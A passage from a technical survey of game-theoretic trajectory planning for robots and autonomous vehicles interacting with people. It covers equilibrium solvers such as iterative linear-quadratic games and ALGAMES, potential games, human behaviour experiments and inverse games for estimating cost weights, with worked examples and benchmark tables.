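3. Replace each player's cost with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature there.
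4. Solve the resulting game backwards with the Riccati equations, which gives each player a new feedback strategy.
5. Move part of the way from the old strategies to the new ones, and repeat until the trajectory settles.

Taking the full step to the new trajectory often made the method diverge, because the approximations no longer held there. A single-agent planner can choose its step size by checking that the cost falls, but this check doesn't work in a game, where one player's cost may have to rise as another's falls. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore mostly used a small fixed step, such as 1% of the full step.

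The method returns feedback strategies that are valid near the final trajectory. They form an exact equilibrium of the last approximate game, but may not even be a local equilibrium of the original one, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's actions affect another's cost.

Its main strength is speed. On one processor thread of a 2017 MacBook Pro, solving the three-player intersection problem took under 8 milliseconds per iteration and under 0.25 seconds in total. The work per iteration grows at most with the cube of the number of players times the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of players usually doubles the number of state variables too, which raises this limit 64-fold.

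To test reliability, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway and started the solver from 500 random sets of strategies. Only six runs failed to converge and were replaced. Most of the other solutions fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom, so the starting guess can determine which equilibrium the robot expects. Five runs converged to odd trajectories in which people came within half a metre of each other, although the cost function penalised distances under a metre.

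The method also ran on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every quarter of a second, starting each time from its previous solution, and converged in under 50 milliseconds. When one participant made an unexpected sharp turn, the robot kept further right and then steered around both people. The test shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real encounter. It provides little evidence about whether people play the equilibrium, and the participant who turned had just departed from it.

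A follow-up, *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin, 2019), removes one source of failure. A change of variables makes the motion of many vehicles exactly linear, so the solver can take larger steps, and it converged faster and more often in three traffic scenarios. For a simple wheeled vehicle, however, the change of variables involves dividing by speed, so the cost function has to keep the speed away from zero, which is awkward for a car that may need to stop for a pedestrian.

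### Solving everyone's conditions together

The crossing's equilibrium originally came from setting the slope of each player's cost to zero and solving the two equations together, instead of alternating between the players. A longer game has an equation for every player's action at every time step, plus equations for the dynamics. Most of these equations are nonlinear, so solvers use Newton's method, which approximates them with linear equations near the current guess, solves those, and repeats.

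This approach can treat a safety distance as a hard limit. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian must keep their total press at or below 1.2, well short of the 1.6 at which they collide. Each player's equation gains a term λ_i, called a multiplier, which acts as a price on using up the shared limit:

u_R − 1 + 0.5·u_H + λ_R = 0

u_H − 1 + 0.5·u_R + λ_H = 0

The Lagrange multiplier on the limit is zero when the total is below 1.2 and can be positive only when the total is exactly 1.2. Such either-or conditions make the whole set of conditions a mixed complementarity problem. *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* (Fridovich-Keil, 2026) writes a two-car lane change this way, with speed preferences in the cost functions and the minimum distance between the cars as a shared limit.

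ALGAMES, the solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues, enforces the limit by gradually finding its Lagrange multiplier. It starts with a multiplier of zero and a mild penalty for exceeding the limit, and solves the equations by Newton's method. It then raises the multiplier according to how far the players still exceed the limit, makes the penalty ten times stronger and solves again. At the crossing, with the ALGAMES settings, each player's press goes from 0.629 to 0.602 to 0.600.

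Pressing 0.6 each is not the only equilibrium. If the robot presses 0.8 and the pedestrian 0.4, the robot is at its best response, and the pedestrian would like to press harder but cannot without breaking the limit. Every split between that one and its reverse is also an equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found such a continuous range of equilibria in three-car traffic, with some favouring one car and some another. ALGAMES picks the equilibrium where the shared limit has the same Lagrange multiplier for both players, which Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret as a kind of fairness. A pedestrian who has a different idea of fairness, or is in a hurry, may choose a different split.

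Unstable equilibria also satisfy the equations. At the narrower crossing, a solver that starts from a symmetrical guess returns the unstable equilibrium where both press 0.4, which turn-taking would almost never reach.

ALGAMES returns open-loop strategies and finds local equilibria. The work per Newton step grows with the cube of the number of players. Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared its speed with that of the iterative linear-quadratic method, planning five seconds ahead on an unspecified computer. These are average times in milliseconds over 100 runs:

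| Scenario | Players | ALGAMES | Iterative linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merging | 2 | 38 | 104 |
| Ramp merging | 3 | 89 | 197 |
| Ramp merging | 4 | 860 | 705 |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 | 752 |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 | 362 |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 | 1,905 |

Each run ended when the trajectories respected the safety limits closely enough. This stopping rule favors ALGAMES, because the linear-quadratic method can only discourage violations with large penalties. In the two- and four-player intersections, the penalty had to be ten times stronger than elsewhere, which slowed the method down. With four players, both solvers took much longer than a tenth of a second when starting from scratch.

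Replanning from the previous solution is much quicker. With three cars merging, ALGAMES updated its plan in 14 milliseconds on average, but the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so a few updates must have taken far longer. A robot needs something safe to do while it waits. The solver also failed outright in 5 of 1,000 merging problems. In these cases, the initial guess typically had one car driving through another, and the solver could not separate them.

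Computing an equilibrium while the robot is moving reduces freezing when it works. In 100 simulated merges onto a crowded motorway, ALGAMES got the car into a gap 96% of the time. A planner that assumed the other cars would hold their speed waited for all of them to pass in 85% of runs. The traffic in these simulations used the same planning method as the merging car, so it made room much as the game predicted.

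Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tested two cars that solve the game separately. They gave the cars different initial guesses, and in a third of the 100 runs the cars' first solutions were incompatible. After repeated replanning, the mismatch remained in only two runs. It often disappeared because one of the two outcomes was no longer possible, for instance when a car was running out of road. This is encouraging for two robots with the same software, but a person may not revise her expectations in the same way.

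Zhu and Borrelli (2024), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, report that ALGAMES struggled to converge in car racing. Their alternative solves one quadratic problem for all players at each iteration. It succeeded more often than PATH, a complementarity solver, once they simplified how the model describes the track. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) still calls PATH the de facto standard and says that ALGAMES scales poorly with the number of players.

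PATH solves one game at a time, but a robot may need to solve many versions of the same game with different starting positions or goals. Fridovich-Keil built an open-source solver that handles such a batch in parallel. On lane-change games, an ordinary multi-core processor running this solver finished the batch about 100 times faster than repeated calls to PATH, though this does not mean that a single game is solved 100 times faster. A graphics processor was no faster on games of this size. The speedup matters most for planners like that of Peters and colleagues, which must keep many candidate equilibria up to date.

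For linear-quadratic games, *NashOpt* (2025) finds every equilibrium. A robot could then at least detect that there is more than one way to pass.

### One function for all the players

Some games have a structure that makes them much easier. The crossing is one of them. Consider the function

P = ½u_R² + ½u_H² − u_R − u_H + 0.5·u_R·u_H

The slope of P with respect to u_R equals that of the robot's cost, and its slope with respect to u_H equals that of the pedestrian's cost. A single ordinary optimisation, minimising P, therefore gives the equilibrium of 0.667 each. A game with such a function is called a potential game, and P is its potential function.

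P counts the interaction term once, while the players' total cost counts it twice, once for each player, and has its minimum at the cooperative outcome where both press 0.5. At the narrower crossing, minimising P also has an advantage over solving the equations directly. P's two minima are the equilibria where one player goes and the other waits, and the unstable equilibrium is a saddle point that a minimiser will normally avoid.

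This structure requires each player to hinder the other equally, meaning that c is the same in both costs. Rescaling can sometimes fix a mismatch. At the shared table, the worker's cost weights drift twice as heavily as the robot's, but halving her entire cost makes the drift terms match without changing what she would do. With fixed plans, the table is then a potential game too. In richer games, there may be no rescaling that works. Zhu and Borrelli object that a potential game cannot represent direct competition, where one driver wants to be ahead at the other's expense. A more everyday doubt, for a robot near a person, is whether the person minds closeness exactly as much as the designer made the robot's cost penalize it.

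Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, extend the idea to cases where agents' intentions are uncertain, such as whether a car will turn left or go straight. They treat each possible intention of each agent as a separate player and show that, with symmetric coupling, the enlarged game still has a potential function. The single optimisation grows with the number of agents, so they split it into parts that run in parallel. All agents must also assign the same probabilities to one another's intentions, which Huang and colleagues justify by assuming that everyone has seen the same past motion.

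### Adding learned predictions

The solvers above need cost functions for everyone, while a neural network trained on traffic recordings can predict motion without any. Recent planners combine the two. The one by Distelzweig and colleagues, called Bayesian iterative best response, starts with 128 candidate trajectories for the robot car and five predicted trajectories for each car around it, all four seconds long. The trajectories themselves never change. Each round only changes how much weight they carry:

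new weight = old weight × exp(confidence × score)

A trajectory scores lower if it would collide with, or come too close to, trajectories that currently have weight for other cars. The robot car's score also rewards progress and comfort. Because the trajectories are fixed, the planner can check them all for collisions once, before the first round.

The planner updates the confidence, a probability, by Bayes' rule. It rises when the revised forecast matches a car's motion better than the network's prediction did, and falls when the network's prediction was better. A trajectory with a score of −1.5, the penalty for a collision, keeps 22% of its weight after a round at full confidence, but 74% at a confidence of 0.2. The planner therefore stays closer to the network's prediction if another driver is not reacting as the game predicts.

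Distelzweig and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 30 lane changes in traffic controlled by a learned driving model. It scored 70.0, compared with 63.4 for the older planner that supplied its candidate trajectories, the 11% gain mentioned earlier. It also scored higher for keeping a safe time to collision, 86.7 against 66.7, so the gain did not come simply from more aggressive driving. On a large set of mostly routine scenarios it did slightly worse than the older planner, 87.4 against 88.5. In lane changes among simpler, rule-based cars, a variant adapted to them scored 84.5, barely above the older planner's 84.1. The benefit seems limited to difficult interactions, and even there it depends on how the other cars react.

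Rounds beyond the first added surprisingly little. On randomly chosen scenarios, the score went from 61.9 with no rounds to 89.9 after one and 90.9 after ten. The robot car normally updates first, so that the others adapt to it. When it updated last, it behaved more like a pipeline planner and did much worse. As at the narrow crossing, updating first amounts to claiming the right of way, and some of the improvement may come from that claim rather than from getting close to an equilibrium.

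Predicting each car separately also worked better than predicting all of them jointly, scoring 79.6 against 70.9 on a set of hard scenarios. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that a joint prediction already includes who yields, so there is little left to solve for in the game. The whole planner took 183 milliseconds with one round and 257 with ten, too slow to produce ten plans a second, though they expect a faster programming language to make that rate possible.

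*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu et al., 2026) uses the network to supply costs instead of trajectories. The network estimates how much each agent prioritises its goal, its distance from others, its lane and its effort, based on the agents' recent motion and, where available, a map. An iterative linear-quadratic solver then computes feedback strategies, with an added penalty for straying from a reference behaviour. The weight on that penalty rises from 0.5 towards 5 as agents get close to each other or to an obstacle, which keeps the strategies closer to the reference where a mistake would be most dangerous.

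They compared it with an earlier game planner that keeps this weight fixed, an open-loop game solver and a pipeline planner. The table gives the number of collisions over 50 simulated trials:

| Task | Liu and colleagues | Fixed weight | Open-loop game | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents swap places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 agents swap places | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 agents swap places | 4 | 7 | 15 | 12 |
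| 5 cars at a ramp merge | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With two or four agents, the pipeline was as safe as the new method, and with four it was safer than the open-loop game. The new method's advantage appears in the merge and the 20-agent crowd. The counts are small. Liu and colleagues also describe 500 place-swapping trials without a collision, which is hard to reconcile with the two collisions among four agents.

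In the hardware test, two small robots and one human participant swapped places and crossed paths. Planning took 35 milliseconds per step on an Intel NUC, a compact desktop computer, with at most 15 solver iterations. The training data for this test came from people steering with joysticks. But in the simulations, the network learned from "expert" behaviour generated by a game solver, so those results show how well the method recovers the costs of agents that actually play the game.

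## How closely people behave as the games assume

Solving a game quickly helps a robot only if people do roughly what the solution predicts. Many of the planners described so far were tested only on simulated people who were playing the same game. Other researchers have compared equilibria with how real people push, walk and drive. Researchers can't observe people's cost functions directly, so a departure from the predicted equilibrium may only mean that they guessed those functions wrongly.

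### Pushing against a partner

*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) avoided much of this problem by building the costs into the apparatus. Two people sat side by side, each holding the handle of a robotic device, and moved a cursor forward to touch a bar 15 centimetres wide. The device simulated a spring that pulled back on the hand, and the spring's stiffness depended on how far left or right both players were. The players were told to do the task as easily as possible.

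The stiffnesses copied the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory where each player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. One end of each bar stood for cooperating and the other for defecting. This was the stiffness a player felt, in units of 0.19 newtons per centimetre:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 10 |
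| Player defects | 0 | 7 |

With the bar 10 centimetres away, each person would end up pushing against 5.7 newtons if both cooperated and 13.3 newtons if both defected. The Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

The players knew none of this, and they could not see each other's hands or feel each other's springs. They had 40 trials to learn the layout before the ends of the bars were reassigned. Eight pairs played 20 such sets. Eight other people played alone, with one handle in each hand.

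At the start of a set, all four outcomes were about equally common. The pairs defected together more and more often, and their rate of joint cooperation fell below chance. The people playing alone learned to cooperate between their two hands and almost stopped defecting with both. Since people could find the cooperative solution when one person bore both costs, the task was not simply too difficult for the pairs.

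It is much weaker evidence that people anticipate each other. In the stiffness table, defecting saves a player 3 units whatever the partner does, so someone who treated the partner as random interference and drifted towards whichever side felt lighter would also end up defecting. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that players in their games could reach the equilibrium while ignoring the other person's actions. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* offers an explanation of this kind, based on simple trial-and-error learning. The players had 40 tries in which to learn, but a pedestrian may meet a robot only once.

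The second game was closer to the shared table. Two players moved a virtual mass whose position was the sum of their hand movements. One could see only how far up it was and the other only how far across, and each had to bring that coordinate to a target. They would have saved effort by both pulling diagonally, at 45 degrees. In the Nash equilibrium, each player pulls only along their own coordinate. Another eight pairs tended towards the equilibrium on average, and eight people playing alone tended towards the diagonal, but individual pairs varied considerably. The average is therefore of limited help to a robot, which has to deal with a particular partner.

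People cooperate almost half the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where they know the rules and choose explicitly. Braun and colleagues suggest that their players might have cooperated more if they had known how much effort they were causing each other.

*Computational joint action* describes a task in which a virtual spring connects two players. Each player has to pass through a point that only he or she can see while keeping the spring force low. The task has two Nash equilibria, which differ in the order of the points, and in each one the players follow the same path through both points. A player's best path therefore depends on which order the partner takes, so a player cannot do well by ignoring the partner.

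### Walking past each other

In *Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior*, Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues (2016) recorded four pairs of people walking towards and past each other. The walkers were 27 years old on average, and each knew where the other was going. The study used 17 arrangements of start and goal positions, and the walkers' paths crossed in 10 of them. The recordings produced 1,020 individual trajectories.

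In the model, each walker chooses one of the trajectories that he or she had walked between the same two marks, including those from other arrangements. A collision has infinite cost. For each arrangement, Turnwald and colleagues computed the Nash equilibria and checked whether these pairs of trajectories were closer than the other pairs to what the two people had done together.

They compared this with a pipeline-style model in which each walker predicts that the other will head for the goal at constant speed, then picks the cheapest trajectory given that prediction. They also tried a sequential game in which the person who usually entered the recording area first chose first. The table gives the number of arrangements, out of 17, in which the model's choices were significantly closer to the real walks:

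| What walkers minimise | Nash, choosing together | Nash, one after the other | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Curvature, weighted by distance and direction to the goal | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Time | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Time, acceleration and not facing the goal | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Straying from the goal or preferred speed, and closeness to the other walker | 10 | 10 | 2 |

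The game did better than prediction alone with every cost function, which supports Trautman's argument that people adjust to each other. But the 17 out of 17 result means only that the equilibria resembled real behaviour more than the other combinations did, and some of those combinations would have ended in a collision. There can also be several equilibria, and the model does not predict which one the walkers will choose.

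The results also do not settle whether one walker leads. The sequential game scored lower, but its equilibria were not significantly further from the real walks. The game produced fewer equilibria, which made the statistical test less sensitive. Earlier experiments that Turnwald and colleagues cite did find different roles. The person who passed first mainly adjusted speed, while the one who gave way adjusted both speed and path.

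The walkers may not have been purely self-interested either. Turnwald and colleagues also tested Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody's cost can fall without somebody else's rising. With the first four cost functions, these outcomes were all Nash equilibria too, and both explanations fitted about equally well. With the last one, which penalises closeness, the Pareto-optimal outcomes matched the walkers' behaviour in 15 arrangements, while the Nash equilibria matched it in only 10.

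### Noise, limited reasoning and risk

To plan with noisy rationality, a robot needs a probability for each action u that the person might take. The usual formula is

P(u) = exp(−β·cost(u)) / Σ exp(−β·cost(u′))

The sum covers all available actions u′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the inverse temperature from Fisac and colleagues' overtaking test. The higher it is, the more reliably the person picks the action with the lowest cost.

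Suppose the robot at the crossing presses 0.667. The pedestrian can either press 0.667, her equilibrium action, at a cost of −0.222, or press 1, as she would at an empty crossing, at a cost of −0.167. If she presses 1, the total is 1.667 and they collide.

| β | Chance she presses 0.667 | Chance she presses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% |

A 43% chance of walking into a robot looks absurd. It is this high because the crossing game has no separate penalty for a collision, so the costs of the two actions differ by only 0.056. If a collision adds 0.5 to her cost, the chance falls to 6% even at β = 5. Setting β = 50 without the penalty also gives 6%, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the cost. From these choices alone, the robot cannot tell a careless person who strongly dislikes collisions from a careful one who has no special dislike of them.

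Noisy rationality accounts for slips, such as setting off slightly too fast, that are common when they reduce a person's payoff only a little and rare when they reduce it a lot. It is less suited to mistakes that always go in the same direction. Level-k reasoning can explain some of these. A level-0 player does not reason about what others will choose. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

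If a level-0 player at the crossing presses 1, a level-1 player presses 0.5, a level-2 player 0.75 and a level-3 player 0.625. These are the same steps as in iterated best response, except that a person may stop after one or two of them. Two level-0 players collide. Two level-1 players both hang back because each expects the other to press 1.

A risk-sensitive person cares about how widely the possible costs vary, as well as their average. Suppose the pedestrian thinks the robot is equally likely to press 0 or 1. If she minimises her average cost, she presses 0.75. If she minimises the average plus four times the variance, she presses 0.5, as though the robot were certain to press 1. A risk-seeking pedestrian who minimises the average minus twice the variance presses 1. Risk sensitivity can therefore explain why someone hesitates in front of an unpredictable vehicle, or takes a chance on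 its stopping, even when she correctly predicts its average behaviour.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) study another kind of mistake in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*. They object that most game models assume drivers know every other vehicle's true cost function. In their hypergame, each driver plays the game as he or she understands it, which may differ from the real one. The same idea applies to the earlier example of the pedestrian who thinks the robot is timid. Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulated lane changes, so it is not yet clear how well it describes real drivers.

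### Turning at a busy intersection

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models with ordinary traffic. They filmed a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada, by drone at midday. The recording covers 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points.

The study focused on cars turning left or right. Each second, the researchers set up a new game covering the next five seconds. Each driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car or starting the turn, and then a trajectory that carries it out. Drivers want to make progress, keep a safe gap and give way to pedestrians, and the last of these carries half the total weight. Pedestrians are not players in the game.

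The models differed in how drivers choose a manoeuvre:

- Level-0 drivers consider only their own costs. Optimists assume that others will do whatever suits them best, and cautious drivers prepare for the worst.
- A mixed population contains both level-0 drivers and level-1 drivers, who respond to them. The fitted mixture was about half and half.
- Nash drivers play an equilibrium but make random errors, which are less likely the more they cost.

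All the models included noise. The Nash models compute the equilibrium as if nobody made errors, then add the errors. In the better-known quantal response equilibrium, players also allow for each other's errors. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* examines noisy equilibria in physical tasks.

The models also differed in how drivers pick a trajectory and in which trajectories they consider for the other cars. A driver might consider only one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre, or also consider random variations or the most extreme trajectories the car could follow. The Nash models that included the extreme trajectories fitted the data best.

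To test prediction, Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted the models to a random 75% of the data and applied them to the rest, repeating this 30 times. The Nash models again did best, except for the version that considered only one typical trajectory, which was the worst of all 25. An equilibrium model seems to need a realistic range of things that other drivers might do. Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend using one of the simpler models when a planner has time to consider only one trajectory per car.

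The driver's situation mattered more than the choice of model. In one of the best-fitting Nash models, the average β was 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for those midway through a right turn. On the study's scale, giving up 4 metres of progress over the next five seconds lowers a driver's utility by 0.01. A manoeuvre with a utility 0.01 lower than the equilibrium one is 76% as likely to be chosen at a β of 28, but only 2% as likely at 386. A robot car that used a single β everywhere would therefore rely too heavily on its predictions for some drivers and drive too cautiously around others.

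No model was best in every case. An optimistic level-0 model had the highest average β for aggressive trajectories, at 118 against 114 for the best Nash model. The study did not include a risk-sensitive model of the kind described above, although its cautious drivers, who consider only the worst case, are an extreme example of risk sensitivity.

In these models, β depends on the situation but not on who is driving. If one driver is consistently bolder than another in the same situation, the difference counts as noise. Rahmani and colleagues describe a similar weakness in traditional rule-based traffic models, which capture overall traffic patterns but are less able to capture differences between individual drivers.

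### Can a cost function explain anything?

A sceptic could object that equilibrium models fit people only because researchers are free to choose the costs. At the crossing, any pair of presses at all is an exact Nash equilibrium if

a = u_R + 0.5·u_H

b = u_H + 0.5·u_R

If the robot and the pedestrian both press 1 and collide, the formula gives a = b = 1.5, which makes the collision a rational result for two players in a great hurry. Sarkar and Czarnecki similarly point out that a driver's "error" in their own work is an error only relative to the costs they assumed. Someone who needs a car to earn a living may weigh safety differently from someone who owns several.

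The usual reply is that a cost function has to predict encounters it was not fitted to. Testing this takes more encounters than the model has adjustable numbers. The earlier pedestrian's press of 0.8 suggested b = 1.133. If her costs stay the same, she should press 1.033 the next time, when the robot presses only 0.2. If she presses 0.8 again, the prediction has failed. A researcher could fit both encounters by changing the hindrance c from 0.5 to zero and b to 0.8. But then she should press 0.8 against every robot, and a third encounter can test that.

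Braun and colleagues do well by this standard because their springs imposed the main costs. Turnwald and colleagues took their cost functions from earlier research, which also helps, but they set the collision distance for each pair from the smallest gap the pair had left. They also learned which cost function worked best only after trying all five. The choice of cost function mattered as much as using a game did. The Nash model with the closeness penalty matched 10 arrangements, no more than the prediction-only model with path length.

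Sarkar and Czarnecki fixed the cost weights by hand and tested on held-out data. This is a fair but limited answer to the objection, because the held-out decisions came from the same intersection at the same time of day. Each road user also contributed about 11 decision points on average, so a random split may put the same driver in both parts of the data. Predicting decisions at a different intersection would be more convincing. In practice, a robot usually has to estimate costs from motion it has just seen, which the next section covers.

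### When one of the players is a robot

These studies compared people with other people. Turnwald and colleagues expected their findings to apply to robots, because people treat robots somewhat like humans, but they noted this still needed testing.

Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019), in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, made a robot one of the players in a differential game, which is a dynamic game in continuous time. Drnach and Ting (2019), in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, explain that the person held a handle at the end of a robot arm and moved it to a known target, while the robot could push on the same handle. The participants were healthy volunteers. The robot used the difference between the motion it expected and the motion that occurred to estimate the person's feedback strategy, meaning how the person's force depended on the handle's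 speed and distance from the target. It then calculated its own best response.

The second push at the shared table is a simple example. With a drift of y, the robot expects the worker to remove 0.5y, so it pushes 0.25y and expects 0.25y to remain. If 0.55y remains instead, she must have removed only 0.2y. Because she did less than expected, the robot's best response the next time is to push more, 0.4y.

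In the experiments with people, the robot helped more when someone was too weak to finish the movement. As the person improved, it gradually changed from helping to opposing her, which could be useful in physical training. Drnach and Ting contrast this with older robots that either overpowered the person, at some risk of injury, or gave way so easily that the movement became less accurate, but they do not report a measured comparison with either. Li and colleagues report that the interaction was stable and that the partners completed the task with minimum effort.

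The experiment is good evidence that a game-based controller can work with a real person. It is weaker evidence about whether people play equilibria, because the robot estimates how the person responds and adapts to that. It could help even if the person were following a fixed habit.

In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, Hafs, Farr and colleagues extended the approach by predicting the person's control during the movement and accounting for people's limited planning horizon. The interaction stayed stable for all participants and reduced their effort. The controller also identified individual differences that remained consistent over time, which is a reason not to treat all such variation as noise. They found that people adapted to the robot as well and consider this consistent with game theory, though other kinds of learning could produce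 the same result. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues used game theory to predict how 14 people and an adaptive interface would learn from each other as the people controlled a cursor.

Tests of game-based navigation with people on foot are more limited. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that considers different ways for robots to pass around each other before it chooses a trajectory. In 100 trials with three agents, their average closest distance was 2.53 metres, compared with 2.06 for a potential game without this step. They also finished in 16.1 seconds instead of 17.7, although their paths were slightly longer.

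In a hardware test, a pedestrian replaced one of the wheeled robots and deliberately deviated from the equilibrium. This is a sensible check on whether the planner can cope with an uncooperative person, but it cannot show how often people would follow the equilibrium if left to themselves.

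## Estimating another agent's costs from its motion

Sarkar and Czarnecki set the cost weights in their driving games by hand, but a robot that meets a stranger has to estimate her weights from how she moves. The solvers described earlier compute the players' motion from their costs, whereas solving an inverse game means finding the cost parameters θ for which the observed motion would be equilibrium play.

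At the crossing, one observation is enough. In equilibrium the pedestrian's press is u_H = b − c·u_R, and therefore

b = u_H + c·u_R

If both players press 0.667 and c is 0.5, then b = 0.667 + 0.333 = 1, which is correct. An estimator that leaves the robot out assumes that the pedestrian presses as hard as she would at an empty crossing, and concludes that b = 0.667. She then appears to be in no hurry, when she is actually making room for the robot. Similarly, a driver who brakes to let a robot car merge can look like one who enjoys going slowly. This error leads to wrong predictions when the robot changes its behavior. If the robot stops, the estimator still predicts a press of 0.667, but she will press 1.

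The standard methods for recovering a cost function from behaviour, inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning, were designed for a single agent. Some versions treat the other agents as obstacles moving along their observed paths. That is good enough at the crossing, where each player moves only once. In a longer encounter, a person may act differently now because she expects the others to react later, and obstacles on fixed paths cannot represent that reaction.

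Most methods need a list of the terms that the cost might contain, called features, such as speed, effort and closeness to others, and estimate only the weights on them. Doubling a player's whole cost does not change what she does, so even a perfect recording of her motion does not determine the overall scale of her cost function. Most methods therefore fix one weight at 1 or make the weights add up to 1. This also rules out setting every weight to zero, which would make any motion optimal.

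Apart from a Bayesian method published in January 2026, the methods below date from 2019 to 2023 and were tested mostly on simulated players.

### Checking the optimality conditions

In an open-loop equilibrium, the slope of each player's cost with respect to each of its own actions is zero. If the cost weights are wrong, these slopes are usually not zero at the observed motion. The residual method chooses the weights that bring them as close to zero as possible.

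Suppose the two people at the shared table use fixed plans and the drift starts at 1. The worker pushes 0.526 and then 0.105, and the drift falls to 0.211 and then 0.053. Her optimality conditions require the first push to equal q_H times the sum of the two later drifts, and the second push to equal q_H times the last drift. Both conditions hold at q_H = 2, her true weight.

The method needs a complete record of everyone's states and actions, but the calculation is easy. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the conditions are linear in the weights, so finding them is an ordinary least-squares problem. Each player has a separate problem, and none requires solving a game.

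In *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, Molloy, Inga and colleagues tested two versions of the method on a simulated pair of players flying past each other, a scenario based on how birds avoid mid-air collisions. Each player had seven weights. From a complete recording without noise, the first version recovered all the weights to within 0.05%. The second version, which checks the slopes only at selected moments, came within 0.17% using as few as three moments but could not determine the weights with fewer.

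Molloy and colleagues also derive conditions that guarantee a unique answer. The conditions fail when the recording is too short or nothing in it changes. For example, a ten-minute recording of a driver cruising alone at a steady speed would be little help in estimating how much she minds being close to other cars.

The method's weakness is that it treats measurements as exact. Suppose the robot watches many final pushes at the table, each equal to twice the drift that remains, but its camera measures the drift with some error. If the squared error averages a tenth of the squared drift, least squares gives a q_H of about 1.82 instead of 2. More data does not correct this, because this kind of error always biases the estimate towards zero. Molloy and colleagues leave noisy recordings as an open problem.

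### Fitting a whole equilibrium

Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, treat the true motion as unknown too. Their method searches for the weights and the motion together. It picks the combination that makes the sensor readings y most likely, on condition that the motion is an equilibrium for those weights:

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x, u and λ

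subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0

G collects every player's optimality conditions and the dynamics, and λ stands for the Lagrange multipliers on the dynamics. This is a maximum-likelihood method. If the sensor errors are normally distributed, it finds the equilibrium with the smallest squared distance from the readings, weighted by each reading's reliability. Peters and colleagues use open-loop equilibria.

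Suppose a camera above the crossing measures both presses as 0.7, with equally large errors, and the robot's a is known to be 1. The residual method gives b = 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05. But a robot with a = 1 that faces a press of 0.7 should press 0.65, so at least one reading must be wrong. The residual method ignores this inconsistency because the robot's optimality condition does not contain b. The maximum-likelihood method instead finds the equilibrium closest to both readings, with presses of 0.66 for the robot and 0.68 for the other agent, which gives b = 1.01.

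The equilibrium condition also helps fill in what the sensors missed. If they record only positions, the method searches for speeds that fit both the dynamics and equilibrium play. The same equilibrium also covers the next few seconds, so the method predicts the players' future motion while it estimates their costs.

Peters and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles whose paths crossed. They made 880 noisy recordings at 22 noise levels and compared their maximum-likelihood method with a residual method that received smoothed readings. Without noise, both recovered the weights. As noise increased, the residual method deteriorated much faster. In 104 of the 880 cases, its weights defined a game for which the researchers could not compute an equilibrium. That number rose to 218 when the sensors did not measure speed. The maximum-likelihood method had no such failures.

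They also tested both methods on recordings that stopped early. From the first 5 of 25 time steps, the maximum-likelihood method predicted the next ten better than the residual method did from the first 15. In one example, a vehicle turned left early to avoid another that it would meet later. The residual method assumes that the game ends when the recording does, so it could fit the turn only with an extreme dislike of closeness, and it predicted that the vehicles would rush apart. The maximum-likelihood method estimated a modest dislike that would matter later in the game.

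It is slower than the residual method, though, and can converge to a wrong answer from a poor initial guess, because the unknown weights multiply unknown states. The simulated vehicles played exact equilibria, with costs built from the features the method was given. The tests are therefore good evidence that the method works with bad sensors, but they do not cover people who depart from equilibrium.

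### How an equilibrium changes with the costs

Peters and colleagues use a general-purpose solver to find the weights, motion and multipliers together. Another approach is to guess θ, solve the game, compare the result with the observed motion, and improve the guess. Doing this efficiently requires computing how the equilibrium changes when θ changes slightly.

Write z for everything the game solver computes: the states, actions and multipliers. The equilibrium z*(θ) satisfies G(z*(θ); θ) = 0 for every θ, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as θ changes. Differentiating gives

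(∂G/∂z)·(dz*/dθ) + ∂G/∂θ = 0

and therefore

dz*/dθ = −(∂G/∂z)⁻¹·(∂G/∂θ)

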